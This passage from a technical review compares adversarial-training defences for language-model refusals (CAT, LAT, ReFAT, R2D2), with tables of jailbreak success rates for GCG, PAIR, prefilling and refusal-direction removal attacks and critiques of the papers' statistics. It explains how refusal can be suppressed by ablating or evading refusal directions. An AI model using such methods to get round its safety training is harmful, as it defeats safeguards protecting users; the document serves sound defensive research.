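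| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

The original table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the list of training settings treat it as CAT.

GCG became much less effective against every model, although none had been trained on suffixes. The results for PAIR varied more between models. CAT made no difference on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral, but it cut PAIR's success rate on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10%. PAIR succeeded much more often against R2D2 than against Zephyr trained with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues report a success rate against R2D2 of 40% in their text and 60% in their table, while the HarmBench paper reports 47.8%.

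With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. A model that gives no harmful answers in 40 attempts could still give them about 7% of the time, at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The claim that CAPO made Phi-3-Mini robust to all the attacks holds only for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, because the attack with examples succeeded on 7 of the 40 requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the simple adaptive attack, a published method. It succeeded every time against the original Phi-3-Mini and never against the CAT and CAPO versions. However, they used the commands from the attack's public code and did not tune it to their models, so the test was not adaptive in the sense used here.

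General quality fell, with MT-Bench scores dropping by 0.2 to 1.8 points out of 10. Zephyr lost the most, and it also had the most striking gain against PAIR. The section on R2D2's refusals covers how these models handle ordinary requests.

Fu and Wang ran a larger test in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They trained six models with CAT and attacked each with 100 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, making five attempts with each jailbreak prompt. They measured usefulness on ordinary instructions with a win rate, the share of answers that a judge model rates above those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

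| Model | GCG, before → after | PAIR, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

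These results confirm that CAT's robustness extends to text attacks, including PAIR, but the loss of quality is much larger than the MT-Bench scores suggested. Mistral's win rate fell from nine in ten to fewer than two in ten. The trained model also resisted PAIR far better than the Mistral model in the original paper, which had kept more of its quality. The two experiments used different versions of Mistral and trained different parts of it, so their results aren't directly comparable. A win rate also can't show whether the trained model refused the ordinary instructions or answered them badly.

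### Moving the attack into the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea deeper in the model. The attacker changes the residual stream, which is the vector at each token position that every layer adds its output to, rather than the text or its embeddings.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed it for failures that a developer has not yet found. Their reasoning is that a model's inner layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract way than its input does. A developer who cannot find the input that triggers a failure may still be able to trigger it by changing a hidden state. Split the model into a first part f, which turns the input x into hidden states, and a second part g, which turns those into an output. The objective is then

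$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This attack is untargeted, since the attacker only tries to make the correct output y less likely. It acts at a single layer, usually a fairly early one in language models. Many hidden states correspond to no possible input, so the attacker could waste effort on them. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by clipping every changed value to the range that occurs in the unattacked batch.

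Their clearest results come from images. They fine-tuned an image classifier and tested it on 18 kinds of attack unseen in training. LAT improved the area under the curve of ordinary accuracy against robustness by 68% more than perturbing the input did. In a text classifier, LAT's advantage over perturbing the embeddings was only about 1%. They also found that either kind of adversarial training sometimes made a language model more susceptible to a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted through poisoned training data. They did not test whether a chat model's refusals survive a jailbreak.

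### Steering the model toward the harmful answer

Sheshadri and colleagues adapted LAT to refusals in July 2024 by giving the attacker a target. For each harmful request they have a harmless completion c, which is a refusal, and a harmful completion r. If ℓ stands for the hidden states, the two kinds of attacker solve different problems:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\delta}\; -\log P(c \mid \ell+\delta)$$

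$$\text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\delta}\; -\log P(r \mid \ell+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid \ell+\delta)\big)$$

The untargeted attacker succeeds if the model outputs anything other than the refusal, including nonsense, while the targeted attacker has to find a perturbation that makes the model comply. The model then trains on the targeted objective with c and r swapped, so it learns to refuse while perturbed.

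Sheshadri and colleagues compared the targeted and untargeted versions on Llama 3 8B. The untargeted version reduced general performance less, and it was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks. It was much less robust against GCG and prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Both attacks work by getting the model to start a compliant answer, and a likely explanation is that the untargeted attacker seldom produced such answers during training.

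The attacker may change the hidden states only at the prompt's positions. Sheshadri and colleagues give a practical reason for this limit. The attacker works with a harmful answer and the model with a refusal, so a change at the third word of the answer would have no counterpart in the refusal. Changes to the prompt positions still affect the answer, because the model's attention layers use those positions when computing each later token.

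The attack changes layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the L2 norm (the ordinary length) of the change at each layer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers usually gave better results than attacking one, and settled on four at roughly even intervals. They chose the limits by trying a range of values.

They tried two ways of protecting ordinary behaviour, both on UltraChat prompts with no attacker. The first alternates adversarial training with fine-tuning on UltraChat's own answers, and they used it for Llama 2. The second, which they used for Llama 3, penalises the distance between the original model's predictions and the new model's:

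$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\;\|\;P_{\theta}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where θ* is the frozen original. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate UltraChat, which may be a step down if the model already writes better answers than the dataset contains. The KL penalty asks it only to stay as it was. Sheshadri and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and report that the penalty generally worked better, especially for more capable models.

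### What did targeted LAT achieve?

The results for Llama 3 8B are below, in per cent, with standard errors over three training runs. The many-shot attack puts a long series of examples in the prompt and adds a GCG suffix.

| Attack | Baseline | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 ± 1.0 | 3.3 ± 1.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 2.1 |
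| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 ± 1.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |
| Many-shot | 16.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone accounts for 35 of the 42 points of improvement against prefilling, and it also accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. PAIR is still the exception, and its results are the best evidence in the table that LAT does something refusal training cannot.

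The model in the last column was also trained against perturbed embeddings, using the approach of Xhonneux and colleagues. The Llama 3 experiments include no model trained against perturbed embeddings alone, so they can't show how much perturbing the four deeper layers added.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. The table uses StrongReject, a GPT-4o-based grader. With HarmBench's judge, PAIR's success rate against the same baseline model is 54.0% instead of 8.9%, and GCG's is 59.6% instead of 19.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues say the ranking of the methods stays much the same, so the comparison between columns is more reliable than any single rate.

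LAT needed nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama 2 7B Chat, R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of their measures for that model. Llama 3's general ability fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3% on MMLU, while its compliance with the team's own benign requests barely changed (discussed in a later section). The researchers also jailbroke the Llama 3 model by hand, though they found this relatively difficult.

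### Why expect any of this to carry over to text?

The min-max objective doesn't guarantee robustness to text attacks, because these attacks lie well outside the set of changes that the model trained against. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε, the maximum size of a perturbation, relative to the average length of a token's embedding, at 0.05 to 0.1 in their main text and up to 0.3 in their list of settings. If the embeddings of different tokens point in unrelated directions, swapping one token for another moves the embedding by about 1.4 times that average length, which is 14 times the maximum when ε is 0.1. A suffix also adds tokens, which the embedding attack never does.

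The best evidence for carry-over comes from comparing training with and without the attacker. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with CAPO's preference loss, GCG's success rate fell by 52.5 points with the attacker but by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40, without it. On Phi-3-Mini, training without the attacker raised the rate by one request. In these experiments, the perturbations account for nearly all of the gain.

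This is hard to reconcile with the Llama 3 result, where refusal training without an attacker made GCG much less effective. The loss functions may explain the difference. CAPO's loss stops changing the model once the refusal has gained a fixed margin, and a model that already refuses plain requests can probably gain that margin with little change. The refusal training that Sheshadri and colleagues used has no such stopping point. How much the attacker contributes therefore depends on the refusal training it is added to.

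Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. They therefore call the embedding attack a reliable proxy for token attacks, but the sample is tiny. With four data points, the p-value of a correlation is 1 − |r|, so the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation of 0.9925 across four models. All four are versions of Gemma 2B trained with the same method at different settings. Stronger training would probably raise both losses in these models even if the embedding attack poorly predicted how a different model or method would fare.

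Obfuscated gradients are less of a concern here than with R2D2. The unlimited embedding attack broke every model, so the models' gradients were evidently usable, and PAIR doesn't use gradients.

Training on embedding attacks can also fail to improve robustness to text attacks. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is meant to process, such as a web page. Its experiments added embedding attacks to preference training of Llama 3.1 8B in six configurations, which varied where the perturbation was applied and how many steps the attack took. Injections then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, above the 1.8% measured after the same training on fixed text examples. The remaining *SecPO* experiments use text attacks. However, the fixed examples had left little room for improvement, and the task is not refusal.

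### A theory of carry-over, and its assumptions

Fu and Wang give the first theoretical explanation of why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against attacks written in text. Instead of a chat model, they study a model simple enough to solve mathematically, which consists of an embedding matrix W followed by a single attention layer without the usual softmax. The prompt contains N examples of a linear rule, each a pair of an input x and its label y = wᵀx, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict. The rule w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

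In training, an attacker shifts each embedded example by up to ε. In testing, a different attacker shifts the last M of the N examples by up to ρ each, before the embedding. These last examples stand in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error R under the second attack satisfies

$$R \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i}\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

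where the σᵢ(W) are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Since ε is in the denominator, a larger radius in training gives a lower bound on the error from attacks on the raw input.

The proof assumes that the inputs and the rules follow Gaussian distributions, that the parameters start from a particular symmetric arrangement, and that the embedding has no more dimensions than the input. It also assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The condition on dimensions is mild for a language model, because its vocabulary is much larger than its embedding width. The other assumptions are far from realistic for a chat model, and nothing in the setup corresponds to a harmful request or a refusal.

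The bound is also weaker evidence of useful robustness than it appears. Under Fu and Wang's formula, if the embedding matrix stays fixed, the trained model's prediction shrinks toward zero for every input as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero can't be fooled by altered examples, but it also ignores the genuine ones. Its error is a constant, which the second term of the bound allows. The theorem is therefore consistent with a model that becomes robust by ignoring its prompt, much as a chat model could by refusing everything.

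The bound is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT's loss. ER-CAT raised Vicuna's win rate from 36.7% to 65.1% and Mistral's from 15.8% to 29.1%, with somewhat higher attack success rates in most cases. But it lowered Llama 3.1's win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

These results only weakly support the theory, because ER-CAT differs from CAT in both the new penalty and the weight on the adversarial loss, which Fu and Wang set to 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and slightly easier to attack, which is the pattern on Vicuna and Mistral. Fu and Wang also varied the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 and were surprised that this made little difference. They suspect that their optimiser cancels much of the effect of such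 weights, in which case the lower adversarial weight may also matter less. Running CAT with an adversarial weight of 0.1 and no penalty would separate the two effects.

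## How does refusal-feature adversarial training work?

CAT and LAT run several gradient steps on every harmful prompt to find a perturbation that makes the model comply. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. ReFAT instead computes the perturbation by subtracting one average from another, relying on an earlier finding about how chat models represent refusal.

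### One direction in the residual stream

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that a single direction in each model's residual stream controls refusal. Erasing this direction made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

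To find the direction, one runs a set of harmful and a set of harmless instructions through the model, averages the hidden states of each set, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)$$

Here h⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the residual stream at layer l, at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts its answer. Yu and colleagues call r⁽ˡ⁾ the refusal feature. For their analysis, they computed it from 500 AdvBench requests and 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Scaling r⁽ˡ⁾ to length 1 gives r̂, and the product r̂ᵀh measures how strongly a hidden state expresses the feature.

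The "refusal feature" gets its name from how changing it affects refusals. The calculation includes anything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, which could be their topics and phrasing as well as their harmfulness.

### Do text attacks suppress the feature?

Yu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, using 400 requests from HarmBench. For each attack, they kept the prompts that worked and measured how the attack had shifted the average hidden state. In all but the earliest layers, the shift pointed largely opposite to the refusal feature. It matched this opposite direction much more closely than it did a comparison direction from randomly divided prompts. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) later found the same pattern with six kinds of jailbreak, which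 weakened the feature by up to 83%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Yu and colleagues measured only successful attacks. Whatever the attack, a model that is about to comply probably has hidden states similar to those it has for harmless prompts. The shift could therefore result from the attack's success rather than cause it.

They tested this by rerunning the successful attack prompts on each model while holding the feature at its average value for the unaltered requests. Nearly all the attacks stopped working, so they seem to depend on the feature being low.

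However, Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding the direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring the feature might produce a refusal regardless of the attack. A natural control would be to hold the feature at the same high value on harmless prompts and count the refusals. Yu and colleagues instead report MMLU and MT-Bench scores, which barely changed. Llama 3's MT-Bench score, for example, went from 7.24 to 7.07. If those scores come from models with the feature held high, they suggest that the models kept answering ordinary questions, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. But the table labels this condition with the name the paper uses elsewhere for removing the feature, so it is unclear which intervention the scores describe.

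### The training procedure

ReFAT fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature is missing. It goes as follows:

1. Every four updates, draw 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the training data, run them through the current model, and compute the refusal feature at each layer.
2. Draw a batch of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.
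3. With probability 0.5, remove the feature from the hidden states of the harmful requests.
4. Compute the loss on the refusals, and add the loss on the helpful answers with their hidden states left alone.
5. Update the model's parameters.

With the logarithms written out, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(\theta) = &-p\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid \mathbf{H}(x)-\mathbf{R})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid \mathbf{H}(x))\big]\\ &-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid \mathbf{H}(x))\big]\end{aligned}$$

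where 𝒟ᵣ holds the harmful requests and their refusals, 𝒟ᵤ holds the benign data, H(x) stands for the hidden states across the layers, H(x) − R for the same states without the feature, and p for the probability of removal. The first two terms are the toward loss, with and without the attacker, and the third is the utility loss. ReFAT has no away loss, so it needs no harmful answers to train on. Setting p to zero turns it into refusal training on the same data, which gives Yu and colleagues the comparison that the HarmBench paper lacked.

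The feature needs recomputing because each update changes the hidden states. A direction measured only at the start would go out of date, as a fixed set of attack prompts does. Yu and colleagues tried four values of p, and 0.5 gave the best balance between refusing plain requests and refusing attacked ones. They removed the feature from roughly the last three-quarters of the layers (8 to 32 in Llama 3). They made a single pass through the data because further passes tended to raise the attack success rate again.

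The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat and 150 benign prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers to the XSTest prompts. Those 150 examples directly train the model to answer such prompts, and a later section discusses their effect on its XSTest score.

ReFAT takes very little extra computation. Running 64 prompts every four updates adds an average of 16 per update, or half a forward pass per example with a batch of 32. Yu and colleagues therefore count 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass for ReFAT, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT, and 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for R2D2. They say that ReFAT uses 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but that ratio counts only forward passes. Counting both kinds, ReFAT uses about 1,030 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about nine times fewer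 than CAT and LAT. They used batches of 8 for Gemma, so the same arithmetic gives three forward passes instead of 1.5.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. The average harmless prompt is at (2, 1) and the average harmful prompt at (5, 5). The refusal feature r is then (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8).

Take a harmful prompt at h = (6, 3). It expresses the feature with strength 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. Removing the feature means subtracting this component:

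$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h} = (6,\,3) - 6\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.4,\,-1.8)$$

The table shows this result and two variants. The last column measures position at right angles to the feature, along (0.8, −0.6).

| | Hidden state | Along the feature | At right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Average harmful prompt | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
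| One harmful prompt | (6, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| Component removed | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | 3 |
| Component set to the harmless average | (3.6, −0.2) | 2 | 3 |
| Whole vector r subtracted | (3, −1) | 1 | 3 |

Removing the component completely moves this prompt to 0, but the average harmless prompt is not at 0. Yu and colleagues found that the harmless average is also nonzero in Llama 3, and that setting the feature to zero made the model noticeably worse. They therefore set the feature to its harmless average when they use removal to attack a finished model, as in the fifth row. They don't do this during training because it slowed training and made little difference.

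It isn't entirely clear which of the other two variants ReFAT uses in training. The paper's text describes removing the direction (fourth row), but the printed loss and pseudocode subtract the whole vector (last row). The choice may not matter much, but someone rebuilding the method would need to know it. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their experiments because they found no official implementation and could not reliably reproduce the published results.

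In the table, both averages have the same value at right angles to the feature. They always will, because r contains the entire difference between them. Once r is removed, the harmful and harmless prompts used to compute it no longer differ on average in any direction at that layer and token. To keep refusing, the model has to use something else, which could be earlier layers, other tokens, or differences that an average doesn't show. The example prompt's value of 3 might be enough to identify it as harmful, if few harmless prompts have a value that high.

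### How well did ReFAT resist attacks?

Yu and colleagues tested on 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The "removal" attack sets the refusal feature to its average value on harmless requests, which requires access to the model's internal states.

| Model | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Written by people | Removal |
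|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
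| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| **Gemma 7B** | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
| CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

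R2D2 is missing for Gemma because training ran into memory and stability problems. For LAT, Yu and colleagues tested only the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, so its training data also differ.

Refusal training is the most informative comparison because it differs from refusal-feature adversarial training only in not removing the feature. Removing the feature cut the success rates of GCG and PAIR by at least half on all three models, except for PAIR on Mistral, where the drop was just under half. Refusal training alone did not reduce GCG's success rate on Llama 3. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that it did on the same model, but they used different data and a different judge.

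Adding the attacker to training helped much less against jailbreaks written by people. Refusal training alone cut the attack success rate on Mistral from 72.9% to 15.3%, and on Gemma it did exactly as well as ReFAT.

ReFAT's clearest lead over the other adversarial training methods is against PAIR on Mistral, where its rate was 21.8% compared with 39.5% for R2D2. On Llama 3, ReFAT was also the best method against PAIR, at 11.5%, but CAT and LAT did better against GCG. With 400 requests, the standard error of a difference between two of these lower Llama 3 rates is a little over 2 percentage points, so CAT's lead over ReFAT against GCG could easily be due to chance. LAT's lead over ReFAT against GCG and ReFAT's lead over CAT against PAIR are both about two standard errors, so neither is conclusive.

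ReFAT's low rates under removal are the least surprising in the table, since ReFAT trained the model against this perturbation. The paper shows that under this attack, the undefended model opens in a friendly, compliant tone and then gives a harmful answer. The Llama 3 model trained with ReFAT opens in much the same tone but then declines or explains why the request is harmful.

On Llama 3, ReFAT did worse than the other defences when there was no attack. The model answered 7.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after refusal training. This may be because ReFAT trains on the unaltered requests only half the time.

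The tuning also favoured ReFAT somewhat. Yu and colleagues searched over ReFAT's removal probability and layers but ran R2D2 and CAT with their published settings. They say that small changes to those settings often made R2D2 and CAT much worse, but acknowledge that a more careful search might improve the results.

### Is removing the feature close to the worst case?

Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal feature approximates the most damaging perturbation in the allowed set, which would justify skipping the search for that perturbation.

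To test the claim, they compared the refusal feature with 99 random directions. They scaled each one to length 1, added it to the hidden states, and ranked all 100 by how much each reduced the model's preference for a refusal over a harmful answer. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked near the top. Those from earlier layers ranked lower, although ReFAT removes the feature from most of those layers too.

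Random directions are a very weak baseline. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the most damaging one. For a small perturbation, the damage is proportional to the cosine between the two. A random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and the best of 99 reaches about 0.04. A perturbation only 5% as damaging as the true worst case would therefore usually beat all 99. The experiment shows that the refusal feature matters far more than an arbitrary direction, which Arditi and colleagues had already established. A fairer comparison would be a gradient attack like LAT's, with the same limit on its size.

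The printed formulas also make it unclear what the experiment measured. They add the refusal feature, which should make refusals more likely, and they define a safety score that falls as refusals become more likely. The two errors cancel in the ranking and may just be slips in the write-up. For small perturbations, they make little difference anyway, because adding and subtracting the same vector have nearly opposite effects.

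The paper also contains direct evidence against the worst-case claim, because GCG still found suffixes that broke the ReFAT version of Llama 3. In the published examples, the model's answers weren't in standard English. One was in Italian and another was in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues attribute this to computing the feature from harmless instructions that were mostly in standard English, and they recommend using a wider range. They give only a few examples, so it's unclear how many of the remaining successful attacks work this way.

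### Is there only one refusal direction?

ReFAT removes one direction per layer. If a model can use several directions to refuse, an attacker might suppress one that was never removed during training.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients instead of averages to search for refusal directions. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations also control refusal. These combinations form a cone, and larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

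Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one sometimes weakened another in later layers, because the network's nonlinear steps connect them. They then looked for directions that hardly affect each other at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these at once suppressed refusal more often than removing the difference-in-means direction.

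Wollschläger and colleagues modified GCG to also suppress one of these other directions, which was independent of the difference in means. The resulting suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This is the most important result for ReFAT because it means an attacker who can send only text isn't limited to suppressing the feature that ReFAT removes, although the experiment used an undefended model.

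Other work suggests that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at a later token. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This complicates Yu and colleagues' account, in which attacks succeed by making a request look harmless. But it could help explain why ReFAT works, since a model trained without its usual refusal signal might learn to use the harmfulness signal that remains.

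Some evidence still supports a single direction, though. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related responses, including refusals of unsafe requests and replies to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

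Joad and colleagues got different results when they removed directions and counted how many harmful prompts a model stopped refusing. In 26 of 33 combinations of model and direction, removing the direction changed fewer than 20% of the refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories changed between 69.5% and 87.1%. They conclude that the categories share a common core and add features of their own. The mixture of prompts used to compute the refusal feature may therefore matter a great deal for ReFAT, which supports Yu and colleagues' recommendation of more varied instructions. However, the text of Joad and colleagues' paper reports a near-total loss of safety refusals after removing the safety direction, while their table shows that removing it changed at most 14.1% of refusals across all the prompts.

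Coalson and Hong argue that the number of refusal directions matters less than whether they can substitute for each other. In four undefended models, removing the difference in means was enough to defeat refusal, whatever other directions were present. Their method therefore finds a refusal direction, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats this for ten rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far. When they then removed all ten directions from Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate rose from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that removed only the newest direction in each round of training, the rate rose to 97%.

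The variant is fairly similar to ReFAT, which also removes only the current direction and lets the model return to earlier ones. On this evidence, a ReFAT model may well have several refusal directions that fail together. The comparison isn't exact, because ReFAT recomputes its feature every four updates instead of once per round. Removing ten directions also requires access to the weights, but text attacks on Gemma 2 2B still succeeded about five times as often against the variant as against the full method.

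Coalson and Hong also tested DeepRefusal, a successor to ReFAT that removes the refusal feature at random layers and tokens and adds training against prefilled answers. Across six text attacks and five models, the average attack success rate was 3.3% against DeepRefusal, 4.5% against CAT, 2.1% against LAT and 1.6% against Coalson and Hong's own method. Against PAIR, DeepRefusal did better than LAT on two models, worse on two and the same on Llama 3. DeepRefusal therefore doesn't clearly keep the advantage over LAT that ReFAT showed against PAIR in the original paper.

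Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that ReFAT and similar methods leave harmful and harmless prompts easy to tell apart inside the model, so an attacker with the weights can estimate a new direction from different prompts, another layer or another token. ReFAT partly addresses this by regularly recomputing the direction, which exposes the model to many estimates during training, but every estimate comes from the same token position and the same pool of prompts. Brugere and colleagues also describe newer attacks that remove several directions at once or match the spread of the hidden states as well as their average. There is no particular reason to expect training against a difference in means to protect against those attacks. Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT and five other published defences on eight models. Their own method, which makes harmful and harmless prompts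 harder to separate, ranked first on a score that combines safety with the quality of the answers.

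## Did the robustness hold against stronger and unfamiliar attacks?

The robustness held only partly. When other researchers re-tested R2D2, CAT and LAT, the models still resisted most suffix searches. Attacks that reword the request in natural language worked much more often, and someone who tried several attacks could usually get harmful answers to more than half of the requests. The two broadest re-tests leave out ReFAT, so the evidence for its robustness comes mainly from its own developers.

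### What makes a test harder?

Researchers can test a defence harder than its own training did in three ways. They can run the training attack with more search (more steps, more restarts or better code), use an unfamiliar attack, or adapt an attack to the particular model.

In all three cases, the success rate is only a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is, so a low rate could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is poor.

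Faulty code can weaken an attack and make a model look safer than it is. As *AdversariaLLM* explains, earlier versions of GCG, including HarmBench's, check that someone could type the suffix by converting it to tokens separately from the rest of the conversation. In the full conversation, some tokens at the boundary merge, so the search may settle on a sequence that no typed text can produce. A stricter check on 3,000 GCG runs rejected 2% more candidates and affected 94% of the runs. Fixing this and related errors produced the gain of up to 28% mentioned earlier, which *AdversariaLLM* illustrates with Llama 2 7B.

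### The same attacks on three methods

In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) ran the same set of attacks on R2D2, CAT and LAT to compare them with their own new method, which a later section covers. They used the first 40 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyrighted text. The original researchers had released some of the models, and Dékány and colleagues retrained the others with the public code. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

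| Model | Plain request | GCG | AutoDAN | Written by people | PAP | TAP | PAIR | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr 7B** | 85 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 100 |
| R2D2, released | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 45 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| CAT, released | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 70 |
| CAT, retrained | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 27.5 | 55 | 67.5 |
| LAT, retrained with KL penalty | 10 | 45 | 37.5 | 80 | 62.5 | 85 | 85 | 97.5 |
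| LAT, retrained with UltraChat answers | 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 25 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90 |
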